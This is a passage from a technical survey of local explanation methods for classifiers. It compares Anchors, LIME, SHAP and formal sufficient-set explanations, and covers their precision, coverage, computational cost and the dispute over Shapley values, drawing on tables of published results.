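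After choosing the most precise rules, Anchors must still check whether they pass the threshold τ. If τ lies between a rule's two bounds, Anchors keeps sampling until both bounds are on the same side of τ. This can be quick for a rule without exceptions. If the rule's precision were below 0.95, 59 matching copies in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, although the algorithm needs somewhat more copies because it tests many rules. A rule whose precision is almost exactly 0.95 can take a very large number of samples. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

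They also say that the search always finds an anchor, because a rule that matches the input exactly has no exceptions. This holds only if the conditions can single out the input. With the four equal bins per feature from the LIME section, the narrowest rule for the patient is blood type A, age 65 to 80 and weight 75 to 100. A fifth of the people it covers weigh less than 80, so its precision is 0.80 and no rule reaches 0.95.

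### Precision and coverage compared with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors with LIME on three datasets: incomes in census records, rearrests of released prisoners, and loans. They computed explanations for validation records and simulated users who applied them to a separate test set. A rule applies to any record that meets its conditions, but LIME doesn't specify where its weights apply. One simulated user therefore applied the weights to every record. Another made a prediction only when the surrogate's output was above a cut-off. The researchers tuned this cut-off on the test set until LIME was as precise as Anchors, which a real user couldn't do. The table gives percentages for models made of 400 boosted trees.

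| Dataset | Precision, Anchors | Precision, LIME applied everywhere | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, LIME with tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Rearrest | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Loans | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |

Anchors was much more precise than LIME applied to every record. At equal precision, LIME covered about twice as many income records as Anchors, but Anchors covered two to three times as many loans as LIME. Results for logistic regression and a neural network were similar. In two of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the average precision of Anchors on the test records was slightly below the 95% threshold, so some rules must have fallen below it on new records even though they had met it on the copies.

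A user who wants to understand more of the model can read several rules. Ribeiro and colleagues choose a set of rules that together cover as many validation records as possible. On the rearrest data, ten rules chosen this way covered about half of the test records, although the average rule covered less than 5%.

Rules become long when the input is near the boundary between two classes. For one person whom the model placed in the higher income group with a probability of 0.57, the anchor had nine conditions, including race, sex, marital status and occupation. It applied to few other people and showed little except that the input was near the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's weights may be more useful in such cases.

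### Whether people predict the model better from rules or weights

*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a forerunner of the Anchors paper, judges explanations by how often people think they can predict the model after seeing them, how often they are right, and how much effort it takes.

The 2018 paper tested this with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They studied some predictions, saw one or two explanations, and then predicted what the model would do with new inputs. The researchers told them to answer only if they were very confident and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. The test used the income and rearrest data, plus two photographs that a model answered questions about. The table gives percentages for LIME and then Anchors. The last column, calculated here by multiplying the other two, is approximate.

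| Task | Right when they answered | Answered | Right out of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 68 / 100 | 89 / 43 | 61 / 43 |
| Income, two explanations | 90 / 87 | 79 / 62 | 71 / 54 |
| Rearrest, one explanation | 98 / 98 | 55 / 25 | 54 / 24 |
| Rearrest, two explanations | 73 / 96 | 63 / 45 | 46 / 43 |
| First photograph | 58 / 93 | 72 / 32 | 41 / 30 |
| Second photograph | 76 / 99 | 54 / 27 | 41 / 27 |

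Students who saw rules were rarely wrong, and they usually recognised when a rule didn't apply. After one explanation on the income data, they took 13 seconds per prediction instead of 29. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred Anchors. But students who saw LIME's weights predicted more cases correctly in all six comparisons, because they attempted more. Which explanation is better depends on how harmful a wrong prediction is compared with no prediction.

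Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, argue that letting people skip cases favours narrow explanations, and note that people could score well in the 2018 study by guessing the true answer, since the models were usually right. In their own study, participants had to predict every case, and the model was right in half of them. They also measured how well people did after seeing the same examples without explanations. The study collected more than 2,100 responses from 32 undergraduates.

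On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11.3 percentage points (p = 0.014), from an average of about 71%. Anchors raised it by 5.0 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.23). The margins of error were almost 9 points each way, so the study doesn't show that LIME is better than Anchors. On film reviews, neither method made a clear difference, with gains of 1.0 point for LIME and 1.7 for Anchors.

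The two studies can be reconciled. A rule that covers a tenth of all records is little help with the rest, so it works well when people may skip cases and poorly when they must judge every one. Weights give some guidance about every record, but it is sometimes wrong.

Evidence also suggests that people misjudge where an explanation stops applying. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants answered questions about what an explanation stated and what it left unspecified. For a logistic regression, they were substantially less accurate about the unspecified information with every type of explanation. For a decision tree, the same was true of every type except counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would alter the prediction.

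Asking people which explanations they like is a poor substitute for testing whether the explanations help. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, 12 participants described rules as useful and easy to understand, and 8 described feature weights as helpful. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped.

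### Rules with no exceptions in a sample

Anchors allows a small share of exceptions and draws new copies as it goes. One can instead fix a sample of inputs in advance, record the model's prediction for each, and allow no exceptions within it. The sample could be the training data, a set of generated inputs or a mixture. Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, define such explanations by replacing the input space with a sample T in the definition of a sufficient set:

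for every x in T, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

A set S that meets this condition is sufficient on the sample. If no feature can be dropped from S without breaking the condition, S is a minimal explanation for the sample.

Checking a rule only against a sample makes computation much easier. If the sample has m rows and n features, testing a set of features means comparing each row with the explained input, which takes on the order of mn steps. The deletion algorithm runs this test once per feature, so it needs on the order of mn² steps. With 10,000 rows and 100 features, that is about 100 million comparisons. The time doesn't depend on how complicated the model is, whereas testing a set over the whole input space is co-NP-complete for tree ensembles and neural networks.

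A rule that holds throughout the sample may fail outside it. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, a model has four yes/no features and predicts class 1 if the first two are both 1 or the last two are both 1. For an input with all four at 1, the exact minimal explanations are the first pair and the last pair. But in their sample of six inputs, the second feature is 1 whenever the first is. The model therefore predicts class 1 for every sampled input whose first feature is 1, even though it predicts class 0 when only that feature is 1.

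The same can happen to the high-risk patient if the sample comes from the clinic for over-60s. Everyone there is old enough, so {weight} is sufficient on the sample and the algorithm can drop age from the explanation. But the model predicts low risk for a 40-year-old who weighs 85.

An explanation is optimistic if it is presented as sufficient but some input satisfies it and gets a different prediction. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) describes sample-based explanations in general as optimistic, because adding rows to the sample can reveal exceptions. A set may then need more features to remain sufficient. Contrastive sets are pessimistic by comparison. If a row in the sample shows that changing certain features alters the prediction, later rows cannot refute this, though they might show that changing fewer features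 is enough.

### Explanations that contradict each other

Rules that have no exceptions in a sample can also contradict each other on cases outside it. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a model that decides whether an animal is a mammal. The explanation for calling a mouse a mammal might be that it feeds its young milk, and the explanation for calling an eagle a non-mammal might be that it lays eggs. Neither rule has an exception in a sample where no animal does both. But a platypus does both, so one rule implies that the model calls it a mammal and the other implies that it doesn't.

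Exact explanations over the whole input space can't contradict each other in this way, since an input that satisfied both would need two different predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that anchors can, but consider this unlikely. They suggest warning the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold. But the platypus example shows that even a threshold of 1 wouldn't prevent contradictions if the relevant inputs are missing from the sample.

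Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that no method working from a sample can give every input an explanation, leave out all unnecessary features, and guarantee that explanations never conflict. Their proof uses three inputs with two yes/no features each. The input (0, 1) is in class 0, (1, 0) is in class 1, and (0, 0) is in class 2. The only minimal explanation for (0, 1) is "the second feature is 1", and the only one for (1, 0) is "the first feature is 1". These explanations conflict because the input (1, 1) satisfies both, but they are for different classes.

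One of the three demands must therefore be dropped. Amgoud and colleagues would drop minimality, because people may have a legal right to an explanation, and when explanations contradict each other, at least one is wrong. They try two ways of doing this on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. Based on the sample alone, the minimal explanation for calling an antelope a mammal is that it gives milk, and for calling a crow a bird, that it has feathers. No animal in the data has both properties, but the two rules would conflict for an animal that did.

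The first remedy accepts only explanations that conflict with no other possible explanation from the sample. For the antelope, this can take 14 of the 16 features, so the rule is almost useless for any other animal. The second remedy trains a decision tree that agrees with the model on every row of the sample, then explains the tree over the whole input space. The antelope's explanation is again that it gives milk, and the crow's becomes "has feathers and gives no milk". These explanations are short and consistent, but they are exact for the tree, which may disagree with the model outside the sample.

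For the boosted-tree animal classifier in the section on exact explanations, the published scores happen to give the same two explanations. Milk alone guarantees "mammal", and feathers guarantee "bird" only if the animal gives no milk. For this classifier, the surrogate tree would have led to the right answer.

### A nine-row example

Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues compare several methods on a small table with five yes/no features. The input to explain is row 9, which has the value 1 for every feature and belongs to class 1. Any other row therefore differs from row 9 in exactly the features where it has a 0.

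| Row | Class | Features equal to 1 | Features equal to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A, B, C | D, E |
| 2 | 0 | B, C, D, E | A |
| 3 | 0 | A, B, D, E | C |
| 4 | 0 | B, C, D | A, E |
| 5 | 0 | A, C, E | B, D |
| 6 | 0 | A, C | B, D, E |
| 7 | 1 | A, C, D, E | B |
| 8 | 1 | A, B, E | C, D |
| 9 | 1 | A, B, C, D, E | none |

A rule excludes a row of class 0 only if it includes at least one feature that is 0 in that row. Every exact rule must therefore include A to exclude row 2 and C to exclude row 3. To exclude rows 1 and 5, it must also include either D or both B and E. The sample therefore has exactly two minimal explanations, {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, E}.

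Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues trained a random forest on the table and ran Anchors on it with a sample size of 100. Anchors returned the rule "A, B and E are all 1", which covers rows 8 and 9 but also row 3, which the forest puts in class 0, so the rule's precision on the table is only two thirds. Anchors had measured precision on altered copies it generated itself, which may have included few inputs like row 3.

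Both minimal explanations have a precision of 1 on the table, but they differ in coverage. {A, C, D} covers rows 7 and 9, two of the three rows in class 1, while {A, B, C, E} covers only row 9.

Marques-Silva and colleagues found a way to compute one such explanation in time proportional to mn, a factor of n faster than repeating the test for every feature. The algorithm starts with all the features and counts, for each row of the other class, how many of the remaining features exclude it. In the table, the counts for rows 1 to 6 start at 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. To try dropping a feature, the algorithm subtracts 1 from the count of each row that the feature excludes. If a count reaches 0, it restores the counts and keeps the feature.

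Going from A to E, the algorithm keeps A because dropping it would reduce the counter for row 2 to 0. It drops B, which lowers the counters for rows 5 and 6 to 1 and 2. It then keeps C because of row 3 and D because of row 5. Finally it drops E, leaving {A, C, D}. If it had tried D first, it would have dropped D and ended with {A, B, C, E}. The order of deletion can affect the coverage, as with exact explanations over the whole input space.

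Cooper and Amgoud avoid the worse result with a stricter definition, which rejects an explanation if another one without exceptions in the sample covers all the same rows and at least one more. {A, B, C, E} fails this test because {A, C, D} also covers row 9. Finding such an explanation takes on the order of m²n² steps, which is polynomial but can be slow. With 10,000 rows and 100 features, that is a trillion steps, compared with a million for the counter algorithm.

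### The cost of finding a short rule

Finding a minimal explanation for a sample is easy, but finding a smallest one is hard. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that deciding whether a rule with at most k features exists is NP-complete. For each row of the other class, the rule must include a feature on which that row differs from the instance being explained, and choosing the fewest features that do this is a well-known hard problem. Listing all minimal explanations can also be impractical, as it can be for exact explanations over the whole input space.

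In practice, finding a smallest rule may still be feasible. Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their algorithms on 30 datasets with between 1,000 and more than a million rows and between 10 and 250 features. Computing one minimal explanation took at most 71 seconds, and computing a smallest one took at most 67. These times exclude the earlier step of finding all the contrastive sets, which took less than 250 seconds on 23 of the datasets but almost nine hours on the slowest. The algorithms explained the labels recorded in the datasets rather than the predictions of trained models, so the experiments measure speed but not how well the explanations match a model.

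Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider (2023), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations*, also require coverage. They ask whether a rule with at most k features can cover at least c other rows of the same class with no exceptions in the dataset. They call such a rule an anchor, although Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors may have exceptions. The problem is NP-hard, so they look for properties of the data or the rule that make it manageable.

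Limiting the rule's length helps only if the limit is very low. With 100 features, there are about 162,000 possible rules with exactly three features, which a computer can check one by one, but 1.2 billion with six. Ordyniak and colleagues show that no algorithm is likely to avoid this kind of growth in general, even when the rule doesn't have to meet a coverage requirement.

The search becomes much easier if, in addition, every row of the other class differs from the explained input in only a few features. Earlier research found that the number of differing features is often surprisingly small in real data. The algorithm can pick a row that the current rule doesn't exclude and try each of the features that would exclude it. If no such row differs in more than 5 features, a search for a six-feature rule has at most 5⁶ = 15,625 branches, however many features the dataset has. The algorithm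 then counts the rows covered by each rule it finds.

Ordyniak and colleagues classify 32 combinations of restrictions, and 22 of them make the problem manageable in this sense. Adding a restriction on the coverage c never changes the classification. The difficulty comes from keeping the rule short while excluding every exception, not from requiring coverage.

*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) also limits the number of features, but it looks for the rule with the smallest error instead of requiring zero error. It treats this as a learning problem, in which a rule that does well on a sample should also do well on new inputs from the same source. Finding the best rule of a limited size is NP-hard even when the model is known and is a single decision tree.

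### CovAXp on 35 datasets

CovAXp, proposed by Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues, is a heuristic for finding short rules without an exhaustive search. It builds a rule by adding features and, by default, allows no exceptions in the sample. It gives priority to features whose values exclude many rows of other classes and are shared by many rows of the same class. It skips any feature that would make an earlier choice unnecessary, and backtracks if it gets stuck.

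In the nine-row table, this preference leads it to the longer explanation. It chooses E first and then D. Excluding row 2 still requires A, but adding A would make E unnecessary, so it goes back to E alone and eventually finds {A, B, C, E}. It never reaches {A, C, D}, because that explanation doesn't contain E.

On real data, it usually does better. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues explained 350 predictions of random forests on 35 datasets with 5 to 1,617 features, using samples of up to 10,000 training rows. The averages cover the 322 predictions that every method could explain. GreedyCF is an earlier method that excludes all exceptions but may keep unnecessary features. FastAXp is the counter algorithm, and MinAXp uses a SAT solver to find a smallest rule.

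| Method | Mean length | Mean time | Longest time | Other classes excluded | Own class covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 4.16 | 62.0 s | 600 s | 96% | 26% | 0.50 |
| GreedyCF | 4.54 | 19.6 s | 600 s | 100% | 8% | 0.43 |
| MinAXp | 2.36 | 1.36 s | 216 s | 100% | 10% | 0.44 |
| FastAXp | 3.44 | 0.15 s | 2.1 s | 100% | 5% | 0.41 |
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 0.11 s | 1.07 s | 100% | 13% | 0.46 |

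CovAXp's rules averaged 2.48 features, compared with 2.36 for the smallest possible rules, and were longer than necessary for only 36 of the 350 predictions. They also covered slightly more of the explained class than the smallest rules did, which is possible because a rule's coverage depends on which features it fixes as well as how many.

Anchors was the most accurate method because it covered twice as much of the explained class as CovAXp, although its rules had exceptions for 256 predictions.

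The test favours the other four methods in one respect, because Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues checked the rules on the same samples those methods had built them from. Those rules were therefore guaranteed to exclude every sample of another class. Anchors had built its rules from its own copies instead. A test on new inputs would have shown how many exceptions the supposedly exact rules had outside the sample.

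CovAXp can allow some exceptions in return for shorter rules. The user chooses the minimum share of rows from other classes that a rule must exclude. In the nine-row table, a minimum of 80% would permit {A, D}, which excludes five of the six rows in class 0, with row 3 as the only exception. With the minimum set to 96% to match the average for Anchors, CovAXp's rules were shorter than Anchors' rules on 30 of 34 datasets. On 28 datasets, they were also shorter than the smallest rules without exceptions.

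Requiring a rule to exclude at least 96% of the rows outside the explained class is much weaker than requiring 96% precision if that class is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rows belong to the class and a rule covers 13 of them. The rule may also cover 4% of the other 900 rows, which is 36 rows. Its precision would then be only 0.27, because the model would make a different prediction for 36 of the 49 rows the rule covers.

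## Checking approximate explanations against the whole input space

A rule found by sampling may have exceptions that the sample missed. If a solver can handle the model, it can search the whole input space for an exception. This check works on explanations from any method, as long as they can be read as claims that certain feature values guarantee the prediction.

### Validating, repairing and trimming an explanation

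Checking an approximate explanation takes a single step of the deletion algorithm for exact explanations. One solver call either proves that the stated features are a sufficient set or returns a counterexample, which shows that the explanation is optimistic. For the high-risk patient, the claim that being 65 is enough fails the check, and the solver might return a 65-year-old who weighs 60 and whom the model does not classify as high-risk.

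In their 2019 work on boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues combined this check with procedures for fixing faulty explanations. Their example is the animal classifier with seven one-question trees, which classifies the pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this prediction by the viper's answers about hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the dataset has the same four answers, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The toad isn't venomous, so its reptile score is only −0.0445, and it has no tail, so its amphibian score is 0.0079.

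None of the trees tests for hair or teeth, so two of the rule's four conditions have no effect on the prediction. The other two leave the results of five tests undetermined, which gives 32 possible combinations. Computing the scores for all 32 shows that the model predicts "reptile" for only 3.

The repair procedure starts with all of the pit viper's features and runs the deletion algorithm, trying to drop the features outside the faulty rule before those inside it. This order gives the original rule's conditions the best chance of being kept. The result is the six-condition explanation given in the section on exact explanations. It keeps milk and fins from the Anchors rule, drops hair and teeth, and adds feathers, backbone, legs and tail. Coverage falls from a quarter of all combinations of the seven answers to 1 in 64.

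The repair takes about one solver call per feature. It doesn't always find the correct explanation closest to the original, because finding that one can be as hard as finding a smallest explanation.

An explanation can also pass the check and still contain unnecessary features. The deletion algorithm removes them by testing only the features in the explanation. If a method had explained the high-risk prediction by age, weight and blood type, the algorithm would need three calls to drop blood type and confirm that the other two are necessary.

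### Results for boosted trees in 2019

Ignatiev and colleagues applied these procedures to Anchors and LIME on five datasets: incomes in census records (adult), loans (lending), rearrests of released prisoners (recidivism), risk scores for defendants (compas) and German credit records (german). Each model had 50 trees per class with a depth of 3. LIME requires a set number of features to return, so the researchers used the number in an exact minimal explanation that the solver had already found for the same input. They explained every distinct input in each dataset. The table gives percentages for Anchors first, then LIME.

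| Dataset | Inputs | Optimistic | Sufficient but redundant | Sufficient and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0 / 24.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 97.0 / 75.6 |
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5 / 61.3 | 1.6 / 7.9 | 17.9 / 30.8 |
| compas | 778 | 84.4 / 71.9 | 1.7 / 20.6 | 13.9 / 7.5 |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4 / 94.1 | 0.4 / 4.6 | 0.2 / 1.3 |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7 / 85.3 | 0.2 / 14.6 | 0.1 / 0.1 |

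On four of the five datasets, most explanations from both LIME and Anchors had a counterexample somewhere in the input space. LIME failed less often on those four, but it had the advantage of being given a suitable explanation length.

When a redundant LIME explanation had as many features as the solver's, removing an unnecessary feature left a sufficient set smaller than the solver's. On the german dataset, the solver's minimal explanation was therefore not the smallest possible for at least 14.6% of inputs.

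The next table compares average lengths and running times. The exact explanations are the Anchors rules after repair or trimming.

| Dataset | Features | Length, Anchors | Length, exact | Time, Anchors | Time, LIME | Time to check | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.10 s | 0.28 s | 0.05 s | 0.23 s |
| adult | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.20 s | 0.43 s | 0.17 s | 0.41 s |
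| compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.18 s | 0.37 s | 0.06 s | 0.12 s |
| recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.29 s | 0.52 s | 0.11 s | 0.29 s |
| german | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 0.39 s | 0.64 s | 1.33 s | 8.26 s |

Anchors failed more often when the exact explanations were longer. It stops adding conditions to a rule once the rule passes the precision threshold, so its rules averaged at most 3.3 conditions, even where guaranteeing the prediction required 6 or 9. On the lending data, one or two features usually determine the prediction, and Anchors generally found them by sampling.

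Checking an explanation took less time than computing it, except on the german data. These results apply to the 2019 versions of both tools and to fairly small models. With a larger model, the check could be much slower, or impossible to finish in a reasonable time.

### Whether one counterexample is a fair test

This comparison is strict because a single counterexample anywhere in the input space counts as a failure, while Anchors aims only for 95% precision, and only on the copies it generates. A rule would count as optimistic even if it were right about 99% of the inputs it covers, or if its only exceptions were impossible inputs, such as a husband who has never married.

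The test suits LIME even less, since LIME's highest-ranked features aren't meant to guarantee anything. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, acknowledge this objection to earlier comparisons, noting that some tools are meant only to rank features by importance.

One can test the first part of this defence by measuring how often a rule fails instead of whether it ever does. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, did this for Anchors in 2019. They used binarized neural networks, in which all weights and all outputs of the internal neurons are 1 or −1. Each neuron only checks whether enough of its inputs agree with its weights, so a logical formula can represent the whole network exactly. Adding the rule to the formula leaves only the inputs that satisfy the rule. The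 rule's precision is then

number of solutions with the predicted class / number of all solutions

Counting 3 reptiles among 32 combinations for the pit viper was a small version of the same calculation. The formulas for the networks had between 80,000 and 290,000 clauses, too many for exact counting. Narodytska and colleagues therefore used an approximate counter, which divides the solutions at random into groups of similar size, counts the solutions in one group and scales up. The counter guarantees only an 80% probability that its count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, but its typical error in earlier tests was about 4%.

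Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. The counts were lower on average.

| Dataset | Gap over the whole input space | Gap near the explained input |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

On the adult data, the average rule was wrong about roughly a third of the inputs it covered. Even near the explained input, average precision was below the 0.95 threshold on all three datasets. These failures were not rare exceptions to good rules, as those in the boosted-tree study might have been.

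However, this definition of "near" is broad. It includes every input that satisfies the rule and differs from the explained one in at most half of the remaining features. With ten remaining yes/no features, 72% of those inputs differ in four or five of them. The counts also treat every combination of feature values as equally likely, whereas Anchors builds its copies from real records. This difference in distribution, rather than bad estimates by Anchors, may explain much of the gap, so the second part of the defence remains unanswered.

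### Leaving out impossible inputs

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, stop the solver from using many impossible inputs as counterexamples. They first search the training data for short if-then rules with no exceptions, such as "if the relationship is husband, the marital status is married". These rules serve as background knowledge. If φ stands for all of them together, S is sufficient under the background knowledge when

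for every x that satisfies φ, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

Checking this still takes one solver call, because φ only adds constraints to the search. These constraints can only remove counterexamples, so a sufficient explanation stays sufficient, and some of its features may become unnecessary. Contrastive sets tend to grow, because some changes that would have altered the prediction are no longer possible.

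Yu and colleagues show both effects with a small classifier that predicts a high income for anyone whose status is "married", a low income for other men whose relationship isn't "husband", and a high income for everyone else. For a separated man who lives outside a family, the exact minimal explanation is {status, relationship, sex}, and changing his status to "married" alone would change the prediction. Adding the rule "if a man lives outside a family, he is separated" to the background knowledge makes status unnecessary in the explanation, and changing the prediction then requires changing both status and relationship.

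The example also shows that a false rule can hide real counterexamples. The rule used there happens to hold in the six illustrative records, but many men who live outside a family have never married.

On the full adult dataset, background knowledge reduced the smallest exact explanations of boosted trees from an average of 5.0 features to 2.8, and those of binarized neural networks from 7.5 to 3.0. The smallest contrastive sets for the boosted trees grew from 1.1 features to 2.1, which means many single-feature changes that had seemed to alter a prediction conflicted with the data.

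Yu and colleagues then checked LIME, SHAP and Anchors on 62 versions of 24 datasets. For explanations given as weights, they tested whether all the features whose weights supported the prediction were together sufficient for it. The table gives the percentage of explanations that were correct, first without and then with background knowledge.

| Tool | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized neural networks |
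|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6 / 31 | 38 / 61 | 8 / 48 |
| SHAP | 49 / 92 | 73 / 94 | 59 / 95 |
| Anchors | 24 / 74 | 14 / 73 | 7 / 70 |

Excluding impossible inputs raised the share of correct Anchors rules on boosted trees from 14% to 73%, so those inputs had clearly caused many of the failures. But for every type of model, more than a quarter of the Anchors rules and between 39% and 69% of LIME's explanations still had counterexamples.

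SHAP's high scores may partly reflect the length of its explanations. An explanation that includes every feature with a supporting weight can be long, and one that lists all the features would always pass. Yu and colleagues found that most of the correct explanations from all three tools contained unnecessary features, often many of them. A correctness score is therefore a poor measure of quality unless the explanation's length is also known.

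The filter can exclude real records and admit impossible ones. On average, each rule held for about 99% of records not used in the rule search, but with almost 2,000 rules per dataset, a real record could easily break at least one. The solver would then not count that record as a counterexample, which makes the tools look better than they are. Short rules also can't exclude every impossible combination, which makes the tools look worse than they are. Yu and colleagues find the rules that a particular explanation depends on by removing rules one at a time and repeating the check, so that users can inspect them.

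*Hard to Explain* (2024) uses a general function π to mark each input as inside or outside the relevant context, so the method doesn't depend on if-then rules. Only inputs inside the context count when checking an explanation.

Checking explanations against real records is another way to avoid counterexamples that are impossible inputs. When Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues checked Anchors rules against sampled training rows, they found exceptions to most of the rules.

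In the 2022 experiments, exact explanations were sometimes faster to compute than approximate ones. For binarized neural networks, an exact explanation with background knowledge took 0.15 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for Anchors, 16 for LIME and 183 for SHAP. For boosted trees, SHAP was by far the fastest at 0.006 seconds, and the exact method took 0.08 seconds.

### A comparison that doesn't require sufficiency

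A fairer test for tools that only rank features is whether they pick out features that often appear in exact explanations. Marques-Silva and colleagues ran this test on census data and a dataset of spam emails, using their lists of minimal explanations for naive Bayes classifiers. They compared SHAP's top five features with the five most common features in the lists, and the features in each Anchors rule with the same number of most common features.

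Both tools mostly chose common features, but Anchors chose none of them in more than 2,000 cases. A lack of overlap is a reason to check a rule, but it doesn't prove that the rule is wrong, because a feature that appears in few minimal explanations can still belong to a correct one.

### Shapley values and irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva object to SHAP even when it is used only to rank features. They argue that a feature that appears in no exact minimal explanation of a prediction should not rank above one that appears in at least one. Their argument concerns exactly computed Shapley values, so better sampling would not resolve the objection.

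*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one exact minimal explanation of the prediction, irrelevant if it belongs to none, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. A feature is necessary exactly when all the other features together are not sufficient for the prediction, so one solver call can decide necessity. Deciding relevance can be much harder, since a feature might appear in only one of a vast number of explanations.

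A variation on the running example shows the problem. Suppose there are eight equally likely blood types (A, B, AB and O, each positive or negative), and the classifier predicts high risk only for people who are at least 60, weigh at least 80 and have blood type A negative. It therefore predicts low risk for a patient who is 40, weighs 60 and has blood type A negative. Either the age or the weight alone guarantees this prediction, so the exact minimal explanations are {age} and {weight}, and blood type is irrelevant.

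With the whole input space as background, 2.9% of people are high risk. The share is 23.3% among people who are A negative, and zero once the patient's age or weight is fixed. Blood type changes the average only if it comes first in the order, as it does in a third of orders, so its Shapley value is (0.233 − 0.029)/3 = 0.068. Age lowers the average by 0.029 if it comes first, and by 0.233 if it comes directly after blood type, as it does in one order out of six. Age and weight each have a Shapley value of −0.049. A chart that ranks features by the size of their Shapley values would put blood type at the top, even though it is irrelevant.

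A relevant feature can also get a Shapley value of exactly zero. In an example from Huang and Marques-Silva, a model has three yes/no features and returns the value of the second if the first is 1, and the value of the third if the first is 0. When all three are 1, the first and second features together form an exact minimal explanation. But the first feature's Shapley value is 0, because fixing it raises the average output in some orders and lowers it by the same amount in others.

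Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a four-feature decision tree in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals exist for yes/no classifiers with any number of features.

Huang and Marques-Silva also tested the SHAP software against exact values, using 3,200 inputs to models with six to ten features. SHAP ranked every pair of features correctly for only 3.5% of the inputs. These ranking errors are a separate problem from relevance, and may arise partly because SHAP used a sample of inputs as its background, while the exact calculation covered all of them.

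### What the Shapley dispute turns on

One reply is that Shapley values measure how each feature affects the model's average output. Shapley's axioms require a value of zero for any feature that never changes this average, whichever other features are fixed. Having blood type A negative changes the average from 2.9% to 23.3%, so the axioms don't require a zero for blood type. The value of 0.068 correctly describes how the patient's blood type moves the average, even though blood type has no bearing on what guarantees the prediction.

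Huang and Marques-Silva respond by quoting early work on Shapley explanations, in which any feature with "no influence on the prediction" was supposed to get a contribution of 0. SHAP meets this requirement if influence means changing an average, but not if it means being part of what guarantees this prediction or could change it. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but someone who sees blood type at the top of a chart could easily assume the second meaning and look for the cause of the prediction in the wrong place.

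It is less clear how often this happens with trained models. Proofs that such classifiers exist don't show how often it happens, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of these functions to further research.

### Corrected scores

Huang and Marques-Silva suggest listing all the exact minimal explanations and scoring each feature by how often it appears, with more weight for shorter explanations. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. However, the list can be exponentially long.

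Another option is to keep Shapley's formula but replace the average output m(S) with s(S), which is 1 if S is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then the share of orders in which adding it makes the set of fixed features sufficient. For the low-risk patient, age and weight score 0.5 each, and blood type scores 0.

This score also differs between the two classifiers that had identical SHAP values in the section on LIME and SHAP. In the running example, the high-risk patient's age and weight score 0.5 each. In the second classifier, age alone guarantees the prediction, so age scores 1 and weight scores 0.

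In voting theory, the same calculation is called the Shapley–Shubik power index, which measures how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists several alternatives that researchers have proposed in response to the criticism of SHAP, including scores based on power indices.

The critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue in *The Explanation Game* that the negative results don't rule out using Shapley values in explanations, and propose a new definition of SHAP scores that avoids the known flaws. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) continue to describe the usual SHAP scores as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour. The replacement is still under development. Marques-Silva (2026) presented a version called nuSHAP in July 2026, in *Rigorous Explainability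 by Feature Attribution*.

Any score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features is likely to be hard to compute, because computing it would also decide which features are relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding relevance is NP-complete for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values take only polynomial time to compute. A score based on s(S) also discards information that SHAP uses. It does not distinguish a set of features that gives the same prediction 99% of the time from a set that has no effect.

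## Widening exact explanations to cover more cases

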